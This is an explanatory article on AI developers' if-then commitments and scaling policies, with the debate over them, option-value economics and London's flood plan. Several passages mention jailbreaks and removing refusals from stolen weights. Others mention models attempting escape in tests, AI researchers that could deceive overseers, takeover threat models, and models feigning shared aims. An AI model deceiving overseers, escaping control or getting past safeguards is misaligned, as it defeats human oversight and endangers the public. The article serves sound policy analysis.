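# If-then commitments in AI safety: deferring decisions until evidence arrives

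## What an if-then commitment is

An if-then commitment is a promise that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) makes about models it has not built yet. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, the developer will put specified safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development until it has done so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies of roughly this kind in 2023 and 2024. The policies cover catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out major cyberattacks, rather than everyday harms.

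These three companies are among the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. New models gain abilities quickly and unpredictably, while some safeguards take a long time to build. A company that installed every safeguard now would spend heavily against dangers its models may never pose. If it waited for clear danger, the model could easily be ready before the safeguard. With an if-then commitment, the company decides in advance which safeguard each finding would require, without having to predict whether or when that finding will come.

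Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, wrote a detailed introduction to it in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. His introduction made the term "if-then commitment" better known, though he credits the term to an earlier paper.

### The four parts

An if-then commitment needs a trigger, an evaluation, a safeguard and a fallback pause.

The trigger is the observed condition, usually a level of capability, that puts the promised response into effect. Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire" and Google DeepMind calls it a "Critical Capability Level". A trigger is based on what a model could do if misused, so it can be met before anyone is harmed.

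Developers use capability evaluations to judge whether a model has reached the trigger. Unlike ordinary product testers, evaluators look for the most alarming performance they can get. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to provide detailed information about them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) estimated that anyone with a copy of a model could almost certainly remove its trained refusals for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. The company therefore decided to classify models by their underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of refusals.

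Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, and the company policies mostly deal with two kinds. Deployment safeguards use refusal training, filters and monitoring to limit what users can get out of a model. Security safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A thief who copies the weights can undo the refusal training and run the model privately, without the company's filters. Some developers choose to publish their weights, which has large benefits for research and innovation but gives up the same control.

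The fallback pause stops release or development until the required safeguards are in place. Without it, the commitment would not require a company that fell behind on its safeguards to stop.

Many risks don't need an if-then commitment. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that a developer should adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. He reserved if-then commitments for safeguards that are expensive or need long preparation, and for threats that could do very high damage, such as a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. Fraud is a poor fit because banks might notice the early cases and strengthen their defences before the losses grew too large.

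### Karnofsky's weapons adviser

The main example in the Carnegie Endowment primer is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to. A model that could coach a novice through the work would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model.

Karnofsky sets the trigger at the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he tentatively describes the person as having perhaps $50,000 and six months, probably a college education, and no deep relevant expertise, and says a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. If ten such people tried independently, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one success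 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point.

The percentage also needs a baseline, since a determined person might make some progress with textbooks and a search engine. Karnofsky's ideal experiment therefore includes a control group, to test whether novices with the model succeed reasonably often and more often than novices without it. Nobody can run that experiment, as it would mean making and releasing a weapon, so evaluators use substitutes. Laboratory trials in which volunteers attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty are the most informative, but they are slow and expensive. Most evaluations in 2024 were far easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the trigger.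 A good score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of practical work.

If a model does have the capability, the example commitment requires two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist or terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Neither safeguard was easy to achieve in 2024. Users could still "jailbreak" the leading models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get around their restrictions. Karnofsky gave no guarantee that anyone would solve this problem on a particular schedule.

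A developer that cannot provide these safeguards must not deploy the model, or even store it. But once a company has trained a model with the capability, it already holds the weights it promised not to store. So, as Karnofsky points out, the developer would probably have to pause earlier, once there were warning signs that a model was getting close to the capability. For the same reason, developers try to build in a safety buffer, so that the response starts before the model has the dangerous capability.

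### From METR's proposal to Seoul

The idea first appeared in public under the name "responsible scaling policy". METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed it in 2023 with Karnofsky's help, and credits much of the intellectual content to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, on 19 September 2023, and thanked METR for substantial advice. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should cover: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The first four are the parts described above under other names. Accountability concerns whether outsiders can tell that a company is keeping its word.

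Anthropic organized its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. The company would run evaluations every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning line and the level of concern, so a model that just missed the warning line could grow fourfold before the next evaluation and still be a factor of 1.5 short of that level. If a model crossed the warning line before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check for a false alarm. If the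 danger was real, training would stay paused until the measures were in place.

OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which it would grade its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would release only models that scored medium or lower with their safeguards on, and would develop further only those that scored high or lower. The framework described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* later reduced the scale to two thresholds: High, which calls for safeguards before release, and Critical, which also calls for them during development.

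*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version, the loosest of the three, on 17 May. In the *Frontier Safety Framework* itself, the company defined its Critical Capability Levels and described a range of safeguards, but put off deciding which safeguards went with which level. Its fallback pause was also softer, because if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or deployment on hold or add other protocols, such as more precise evaluations.

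Four days later, the idea spread well beyond these three when 16 companies at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to publish frameworks stating when a risk would be "intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below that line. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The frameworks were due by early 2025, but in December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of such documents, still had none from four of the 16: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute.

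### What the designers wanted

One aim was to create a forcing function, a public target that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off. Once a company has announced that it cannot safely train its next model without better security, its security team can make a much stronger case for money and staff. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security team and several safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. This is some evidence that the effect occurred, although it is the company's own account and concerns effort rather than results.

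The designers also wanted the commitments to serve as a testbed for regulation. Companies could try out evaluations and safeguards quickly, outsiders could criticise them, and lawmakers could later adopt what worked. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. Karnofsky doubted that they would, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

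If-then commitments were also meant to widen agreement about risk. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities within a year and someone who thinks the worry is premature can support the same conditional promise, because each expects the evidence to prove them right. The worried person expects the promise to bring strong safeguards soon, while the sceptic expects it to require little beyond the evaluations. METR said this argument holds only if the evaluations are accurate enough. If they miss real dangers, the worried person won't get the safeguards they expected, and if they keep raising false alarms, the sceptic will have agreed to safeguards that aren't needed.

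According to Karnofsky, a voluntary pause was not among the core aims. In 2026, by then working on the RSP at Anthropic, he wrote that he had never had much hope that companies would bring about a substantial pause without regulation, and that the other aims did not need one. The documents of the time give a different impression. In *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

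These accounts do not flatly contradict each other. A designer can value the threat of a pause for the work it prompts and still hope the pause never happens. METR's proposal also allowed a company to continue if reckless rivals did. Still, a reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken the promise to stop literally, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in 2026.

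### Pauses, good intentions and complete plans

Under an if-then commitment, development continues by default and stops only if a model reaches a trigger and the safeguards are not ready. An unconditional pause would stop development now, regardless of evaluation results. The difference matters to people who think current development is already too dangerous. METR edited its proposal in October 2023 after some readers worried that it might seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. People at METR had different views on the question.

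It is hard to show that a company has broken a general promise to be careful. METR wanted developers to move from broad principles to specifics by naming the capabilities they could not yet handle safely and the improvements they would need first. Google DeepMind's first framework was borderline by that standard. It had triggers but did not fix which safeguards each one required, so an outsider would have struggled to say what the company had committed to do when a model reached one.

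Anthropic explicitly declined to write a safety plan covering every stage up to the most powerful systems anyone expects to build. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, arguing that a full set of levels and safeguards written in 2023 would almost certainly become outdated. Under this approach, developers might never work out the later safeguards. METR considered this possibility for AI with the potential to cause human extinction, where adequate safeguards might require advances in basic science whose timing nobody can predict. It suggested that a policy could commit the developer to an indefinite pause in that case.

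## The objection that developers lack a plan, and the conditional reply

METR conceded that a developer might one day have to pause indefinitely because the basic science was missing. Critics of the policies point to the same gap. They argue that companies are building towards systems that nobody knows how to make safe, and that a promise to respond to each danger as it appears is no substitute for a plan. The best-known proponents of this planning critique are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a halt to frontier development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplements. Simeon Campos reached a similar view through work on technical standards, after studying how industries such as nuclear power manage risk. Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, objected mainly to the policies' effect on the public debate.

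### The critique in four premises

No single text contains the whole argument. Assembled from several, it has four premises.

1. Some failures cannot be undone. Engineers usually learn from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, give the example of Apollo 1, whose crew died in a fire in 1967. NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven spacecraft it later sent to land on the moon got there. The two authors argue that nobody can learn this way about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because the first serious failure would leave no one to investigate it.

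2. Decisive evidence may come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect harm to grow in step with ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect the early signs to be easy to explain away: a model tries to escape, but rarely, in a contrived laboratory test, and perhaps only because it is playing a role. By the time an attempt succeeds, people are used to hearing about attempts. A disaster big enough to alarm everyone would probably involve a much weaker system, and companies might draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, they might say that the world urgently needs a better AI for pandemic defence.

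3. Safeguards may take longer to invent than the warning allows. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told doubters that it would see trouble coming. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the gauges showed a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. Eleven months and a few dives later the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate had its warning, but no theory of what the reading meant or what to do about it.

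4. Companies will not stop when stopping is costly. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, aimed this point at the escape clause, the provision that lets a developer carry on if less careful rivals are about to get ahead. He called it the "white knight clause". Every developer has a story in which it is the good company, he argued. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say that they must be at the frontier to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Meta and Mistral would say that they are keeping power from becoming centralised. A clause meant for good companies is therefore open to all of them, though Campos credited Anthropic with adopting only a weakened version.

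The premises about evidence and safeguards depend heavily on failure being irreversible. If the world could survive a first failure, late evidence would come with terrible losses but still be useful, as it was for NASA. So the critique is stronger when the risk is loss of control to a superintelligent system than when it is a model that helps someone make a weapon. A biological attack might kill millions of people, but the survivors could still tighten the rules. The premise about companies doesn't depend on irreversibility. Even if warnings came early and the safeguards were ready to build, a developer could still decline to wait for them.

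Paul Christiano, whose ideas went into the first policies, agreed with part of the critique. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that developers lacked the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk. He also thought they lacked the security and internal controls even to train such systems safely. Anthropic's preliminary guidance for ASL-4 called for a positive argument that the model was safe, and Christiano expected that argument to require new science. He disagreed with the critics about whether development could reasonably continue in the meantime.

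### Three things "have a plan" can mean

The critics do not all want the same thing from developers, and a company could satisfy one of them while failing another.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a technical solution to alignment. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (2025), they review what companies have offered instead. Elon Musk's xAI proposed an AI that seeks the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to engineer an exact desire into an AI, and that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would have little use for happy humans. OpenAI, and later Anthropic, hoped to get AI systems to do the alignment research. Their objection to this plan is that an AI able to solve such a hard problem could also deceive, and that its human overseers couldn't tell a correct solution from a trap. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no company has shown the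 world anything better than "a vague aspiration or gimmick".

An if-then commitment cannot meet this demand, because it is a rule about when to continue and contains no theory of how to align AI. At most, a developer could make such a theory a condition of continuing, and stop until someone finds one.

A more modest demand, which if-then commitments are well suited to meet, is for a list of decisions covering foreseeable situations. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a published dialogue, a critic of the policies and a more sympathetic researcher both wanted companies to write down when they would stop making models more powerful and what safeguards would be in place at each level. The critic suggested calling the result a "Conditional Pause Commitment" and wanted it to include the conditions for resuming.

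The critic in the dialogue noticed that a company has a reason to promise very little if it expects its policy to bind it, rather than just predict what it will do. The critic thought this explained why Anthropic's first policy left its most important decisions, those for ASL-4, as an "IOU". The sympathetic researcher saw about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would fill in the ASL-4 evaluations and some specific safeguards within two years, provided no model reached ASL-3 first. The critic was more concerned with the other 40 percent, in which people would have stopped pressing Anthropic about dangerous AI in return for commitments it never filled in.

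Campos wanted developers to show that the risk is acceptable before development continues. In ordinary risk management, as he describes it, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as a likelihood and a severity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years. The organisation then searches systematically for threats, estimates each one, and makes changes until the risks fall within the limit, and not knowing how large a risk is counts as a failure.

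Campos found nothing comparable in the scaling policies. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world on its own, without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. METR had suggested a trigger for biological weapons based on whether a model could bring most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only 10 percent of them. That question can't be answered without a stated limit on the risk itself.

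He also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several gave figures above 1 percent, some as high as 5 percent. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence about the actual risk, but the answers show why he wanted companies to publish such estimates. Over a decade, a risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 10 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and a risk of 5 percent a year to about 40 percent, and few policymakers would call either figure responsible if they saw it written down.

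An if-then commitment can partly provide what Campos wanted. If evaluators show that a model is nowhere near able to advise a weapons maker, they have demonstrated something about that model and that threat, but nothing about threats that lack a trigger. The trigger also doesn't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. A developer could address that risk by promising to release no model above the trigger until outside reviewers agree that the risk is below a stated figure. This would still differ from Campos's approach, in which development waits from the start until somebody shows that the risk is tolerable.

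### The conditional reply

The main defenders in this debate were Karnofsky, Christiano and Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy. Their case rests on three claims.

1. Details written now would be wrong. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky warned that many of the evaluations and safeguards then in development could look ill-conceived after another year or two. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued for releasing early versions and improving them, much as companies do with AI products. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, applied the idea to the most dangerous models. With careful work, he argued, evaluators can find out whether a model could seize control from humans if it tried. Nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether it would try. He therefore wanted each policy to contain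 "an explicitly empty hole" where the safety test for such models belongs, with no further scaling past that point until researchers can fill it.

2. People who disagree about timing can agree on conditions. To the argument that METR and Karnofsky had made, Hubinger added a reason why companies in particular might sign up. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, so a company gives up profits it might make later rather than profits it is making now. Karnofsky hoped that conditions could also calm the quarrel over publishing model weights. Instead of arguing about whether open models are good or bad, people could argue about which capabilities would make publication too dangerous, and how to test for them.

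3. A public condition directs work. Besides acting as a forcing function, it gives the people designing evaluations a definite target, as Karnofsky pointed out. Hubinger expected a developer stuck at the empty hole to move resources from scaling into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because nothing else would let it continue. Christiano thought outsiders would benefit too, since a published policy gives them something specific to attack.

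These are good reasons to prefer an if-then commitment to a vague promise of care, but they don't fully answer the planning critique, because a critic can accept all three. If nobody can write the safeguards yet, developers could delay building the models instead of putting off the safeguards. Agreeing on conditions won't help much if they are met too late, and the work may be well directed but unfinished. Support for if-then commitments had spread by 2024. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* cites a policy paper in *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others recommended them. One commenter on the treaty proposal described it as racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop.

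The defenders therefore also need to claim that signs of danger will appear in time. This directly contradicts the critics' premise about late evidence, which none of the three numbered claims does. Christiano made the claim openly. He expected stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before anything catastrophic happened, and put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent, though he didn't show how he arrived at that number. He also wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. He thought continuing was defensible because the current risk was low enough, but only for a developer with a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to rising risk.

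Even on this view, a lot of risk remains. Christiano guessed that very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold, and he thought it reasonable to call a private company irresponsible for causing a 1 percent risk of extinction. The sympathetic researcher in the 2023 dialogue thought a fivefold cut more plausible. If the risk started at 10 percent, these cuts would leave 1 percent and 2 percent respectively, both more than Campos's standard allows.

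### Dangers that nobody has mapped

The hardest objection for defenders of if-then commitments to answer is that the commitments cover only dangers someone has already identified. A developer stops when it sees a capability on its list, so if a catastrophe comes by some other route, the company will carry on without breaking its promise.

Campos noted that nuclear accidents had often surprised the people running the plants. The engineers at Chernobyl, for example, had not believed that such an accident was possible. He objected that the scaling policies included no systematic search for threats they had missed, such as several capabilities that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. *Responsible scaling practices* (2023), published by ARC Evals (now METR), defines a scaling policy as specifying what level of capability a developer "is prepared to handle safely". The critic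 in the 2023 dialogue found the same fault in this definition, replying that a policy can only record what the developer believes it can handle, whereas its actual readiness depends on the facts.

Hubinger's empty hole is an attempt to be honest about this by marking where knowledge runs out. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* feared that people under pressure for results would fill the hole with "the appearance of understanding". They would concentrate on what was easy to see and forget that there was anything else to look for.

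Defenders of if-then commitments had two answers. Karnofsky, who listed unforeseen risks among the limits of the approach, pointed out that many different threats call for the same safeguards, above all strong security for model weights. Such security helps against threats that involve theft, but much less if the danger comes from a model still in the company's possession. Hubinger argued that most dangerous capabilities should rise together, so a test for any one of them gives some warning of the rest. He added that researchers could check whether this is so, and change course if it isn't.

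Some made-up numbers show how much depends on Hubinger's argument. Suppose there are four equally likely routes to catastrophe, and a company has triggers for three of them, each of which works 95 percent of the time. The company then gets a warning in 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71 percent, of cases. Perfect tests would raise this only to 75 percent, because the fourth route has no test. But suppose Hubinger is right, and one of the three triggers also goes off in time in 80 percent of the cases where danger comes by the fourth route. The total then rises to about 91 percent. A correlation between capabilities could therefore do more for safety than any improvement to the existing tests, but not if the fourth route needs abilities unrelated to those the tests measure.

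Dangers that people did foresee also pose a problem. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what commitments someone might have written in 2020. A natural one would have been to pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and the essay proposes that companies now act as if they had made that commitment.

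No company made that commitment, and a defender can say that any trigger written in 2020 was bound to be crude, as the claim about premature details implies. But if people can always call a trigger naive once a model has met it, the conditions will keep changing as models improve and will never bind anyone.

### Did the policies make a pause more likely?

In October 2023, weeks after Anthropic published its policy, the two sides were also arguing about politics. Hubinger wrote that people who wanted an immediate pause presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to get that condition written into scaling policies. He sympathized with those who wanted a permanent stop, but suggested that their best route was still a scaling policy, with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet. He expected voluntary promises to lead to law, because a government can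 see what to do once 80 percent of companies have committed to a standard and the rest are going ahead without it. Christiano agreed that the policies would make regulation easier, and said that he would have significant reservations about them if he thought otherwise.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe (2023) argued that the policies were already having the opposite effect. When they called for stopping, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed, because there was now an acceptable way to continue. They complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the scaling policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. METR had similarly called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Gabe also accused supporters of lying, saying that many privately thought all progress towards human-level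 AI should stop but publicly praised the policies.

The charge of lying is the weakest part of Leahy and Gabe's essay. As one commenter pointed out, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference. Christiano, whose silence Leahy and Gabe had singled out, said publicly that same month that an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world. Their complaint about framing still holds, because politicians who hear that a middle ground exists may well stop listening to the people on one side of it.

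Campos thought the name "responsible scaling" was part of the problem because it suggests, before anyone has run a test, that scaling will continue. He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead, and wanted every such policy to refer to a separate document describing the regulation that would be sufficient. Without that document, he expected companies to lobby for a weak version and policymakers to be unable to tell it from a strong one. Christiano conceded that the name might be wrong.

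In a comment on Campos's essay, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but said the real disagreement was over whether enacting weak rules now would make stronger ones easier to pass later. He thought it would, because AI's growing economic impact would keep creating opportunities to legislate. Campos thought the risks would become serious too soon to count on revising the rules.

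Neither side had much evidence. Leahy and Gabe were reporting their own conversations. Christiano said he was no expert on policy and was relying partly on his impression of what better-informed people believed. Both effects could be real, since a published policy can make a conditional pause more respectable and an immediate one less so. In early 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post wrote that its title was wrong for voluntary policies, though perhaps roughly right for policies enforced through international regulation. The reviewer no longer saw a likely way to get 80 percent of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time. Hubinger replied that his account had always required governments to step in. Both camps reassessed their positions again in 2026.

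### What would test the premises

The premises about irreversible failure and late evidence can be assessed partly by estimating how much a developer learns by waiting, and how likely it is to learn this too late to prevent an irreversible failure. Christiano's confidence in early signs depends on how reliably evaluators can tell that a model has reached a trigger or is about to. Judging whether safeguards take too long to build, and whether details written in advance turn out to be wrong, requires looking at which safeguards developers have specified and how long they needed to build them.

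Whether a company stops when stopping would hurt it depends on what it loses by breaking its word. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise and OpenAI's conduct when its Astra model reached a threshold, both in 2026, bear directly on this question. Hubinger and Christiano both hoped that voluntary policies would prepare the way for binding ones, and that hope must be judged against the laws that legislatures have since passed.

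## When waiting for evidence is the better choice

Economists began putting a value on waiting for evidence in the 1970s, when they were debating whether to develop wild land. An owner who leaves an old forest standing can still clear it next year, but nobody can restore it once it has been cleared. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that appraisals should count this difference in favour of keeping the forest, and Claude Henry made much the same argument that year. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open "option value", or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea with the same name.

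Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the simplest version of the model. An owner decides now whether to clear the land. If the forest is still standing in the second period, the owner decides again, this time knowing what it is worth. Write P for the second-period benefit of preserving the land, D for the benefit of developing it, and E for the average over possible outcomes. Then:

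option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is the owner's expected payoff from finding out first and then choosing, and the second is the expected payoff from choosing now, based on today's averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who finds out more can always stick with the original choice.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information. Preserving the forest in both periods is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. At even odds, an owner who had to settle the later choice today would preserve the forest throughout and expect (320 + 60)/2 = 190. An owner who waited to find out would get 320 or 140, which averages 230. The difference of 40 is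 the option value, which disappears if the owner doesn't find out what the forest contains while the choice is still open.

This argument is easy to apply backwards to AI. The forest's owner delays the irreversible act, whereas a developer with an if-then commitment delays the safeguards and keeps building. A supporter of the planning critique can therefore use option value to argue against building a dangerous model now, since people can still build it later, when they know more.

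The defender's best reply is that training a model, unlike felling a forest, can be undone, because the developer can delete the weights. The irreversible step comes later, when the developer publishes the weights, a thief copies them or the model escapes control. An if-then commitment preserves the option to reverse course as long as the developer actually stops before that step.

The owner in Fisher's forest example also learns just by waiting, whereas Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that well-grounded answers about AI risks might be out of reach until clearly dangerous systems exist. If so, people would learn less from a pause than the forest example suggests, but a developer that continued would get its best evidence at about the time the danger arrived.

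### Lasting harm and wasted remedies

Lasting harm is a reason to act early, but a society also has reason to wait when it can't recover the money it spends. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) included both kinds of irreversibility in one model of a policy to eliminate a pollutant.

In an example of Pindyck's, a policy to reduce pollution costs an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton of accumulated pollution does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. A conventional calculation favours adopting the policy at once, by $0.5 billion. Pindyck compared this with waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage proved to be high. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion and allows an expected $1.24 billion of additional damage, so it is slightly better than acting now. A modest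 change in how long the pollution lasts reverses this result. If it clears at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the additional damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion, and acting now is better.

Pindyck also finds, less intuitively, that the argument for waiting gets stronger if the bad case is worse than before, with future damage of either $0 or $40 a ton. Society adopts the policy sooner or later in the bad case anyway, so the argument depends on how much it would regret having paid for the policy in the good case. This doesn't carry over to a catastrophe that could happen during the ten years. Pindyck's society can always adopt its policy late, with some extra pollution, whereas a disaster of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would leave nobody to adopt one.

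In the model, everyone knows what the policy is and that it works, and only the damage is uncertain. AI developers are also unsure about the remedy. A company that spends two years building protection against the wrong kind of attack can't recover that time, which its staff could have used for something better. Uncertainty about the remedy therefore favours waiting even when the harm is certain to be permanent, provided the developer will understand the remedy better before the harm can occur.

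### The Thames plan

London's flood defences are an example of a policy of waiting in practice. Sea levels are rising at an uncertain rate, and a new barrier across the Thames would cost billions of pounds. Building it too early may mean spending that money on the wrong design, but central London will flood if it is built too late. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, manages this problem with a plan called Thames Estuary 2100.

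Ramsbottom and Reeder described the method in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), while the plan was still in preparation. The planners choose indicators they can measure, such as mean sea level or the number of times a year the existing Thames Barrier has to close. For each one, they set a threshold at which London will need a new defence and estimate the lead time for planning and building it. They then project when the indicator will reach the threshold, and count back by the lead time to find the deadline for the decision. Because the projection is uncertain, they count back from the early end of the projected range.

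The number of barrier closures is a good indicator because frequent closures leave engineers too little time for maintenance, which makes the barrier unreliable. In 2008 the planners used a limit of 70 closures a year, and they have since moved to an average of 50. If the number gets too high, they can raise the river walls upstream and let more tides through.

The plan defers only some decisions. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the agency until 2040 to choose among seven options for the end of the century, including an upgrade of the present barrier and new barriers at two sites downstream. The chosen option must be working by 2070. Meanwhile, the agency and its partners are raising walls that London will need under any option. Land by the Thames is scarce, so the agency wants rights to the land for all of the options until it picks one. Ramsbottom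 and Reeder also recommended foundations strong enough to carry taller defences later.

The Environment Agency checks the Thames Estuary 2100 plan's indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, in 2023, moved the deadline for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The update also made the deadline for the upstream walls 15 years earlier and increased the time allowed for planning the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

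Then, in August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers London might need the replacement between 2050 and 2060. The Greenwich Wire (2026), summarising the story, said construction would take up to 30 years and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes the full 30 years, work would have to start by 2030 to finish by 2060, and should already have started in 2020 to finish by 2050. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, concluded that a decision may be due almost immediately, and added that some in the agency doubt whether the upstream walls are feasible, because so many landowners have to cooperate. The agency's published deadline is still 2070, and newspaper accounts of what officials told ministers may not settle the matter.

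London's planners had unusually easy conditions for waiting, because the sea rises by millimetres a year and barrier closures are easy to count. Even so, over 14 years the date for deciding moved from 2050 to perhaps now, partly because the planners had underestimated how long planning takes. The reviews caught the problem, and London still has a working barrier while the government decides. An AI developer's indicators would change faster, and people would argue much more about what they meant.

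### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show which quantities determine whether a developer should wait. A dangerous capability arrives with probability p = 0.5. If it arrives and nothing prevents the disaster, the loss is L = 1,000 in arbitrary units. The expected loss from doing nothing is therefore 500.

A developer that acts now pays 10 for safeguards designed before anyone has seen the danger. These safeguards fail 8 percent of the time, so the developer's expected loss is 10 + 0.5 × 0.08 × 1,000 = 50.

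A developer that waits pays 12 for its safeguards, and only if the trigger fires. By then it knows more, so they fail just 1 percent of the time. But the evaluators may miss the trigger or spot it too late, with probability m = 2 percent, and the developer may break its promise, with probability k = 3 percent. If these two failures are independent, the plan goes ahead with probability s = (1 − m)(1 − k), or about 0.951. The expected loss is:

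p[s(12 + 0.01L) + (1 − s)L] = 0.5 × [0.951 × 22 + 0.049 × 1,000] ≈ 35

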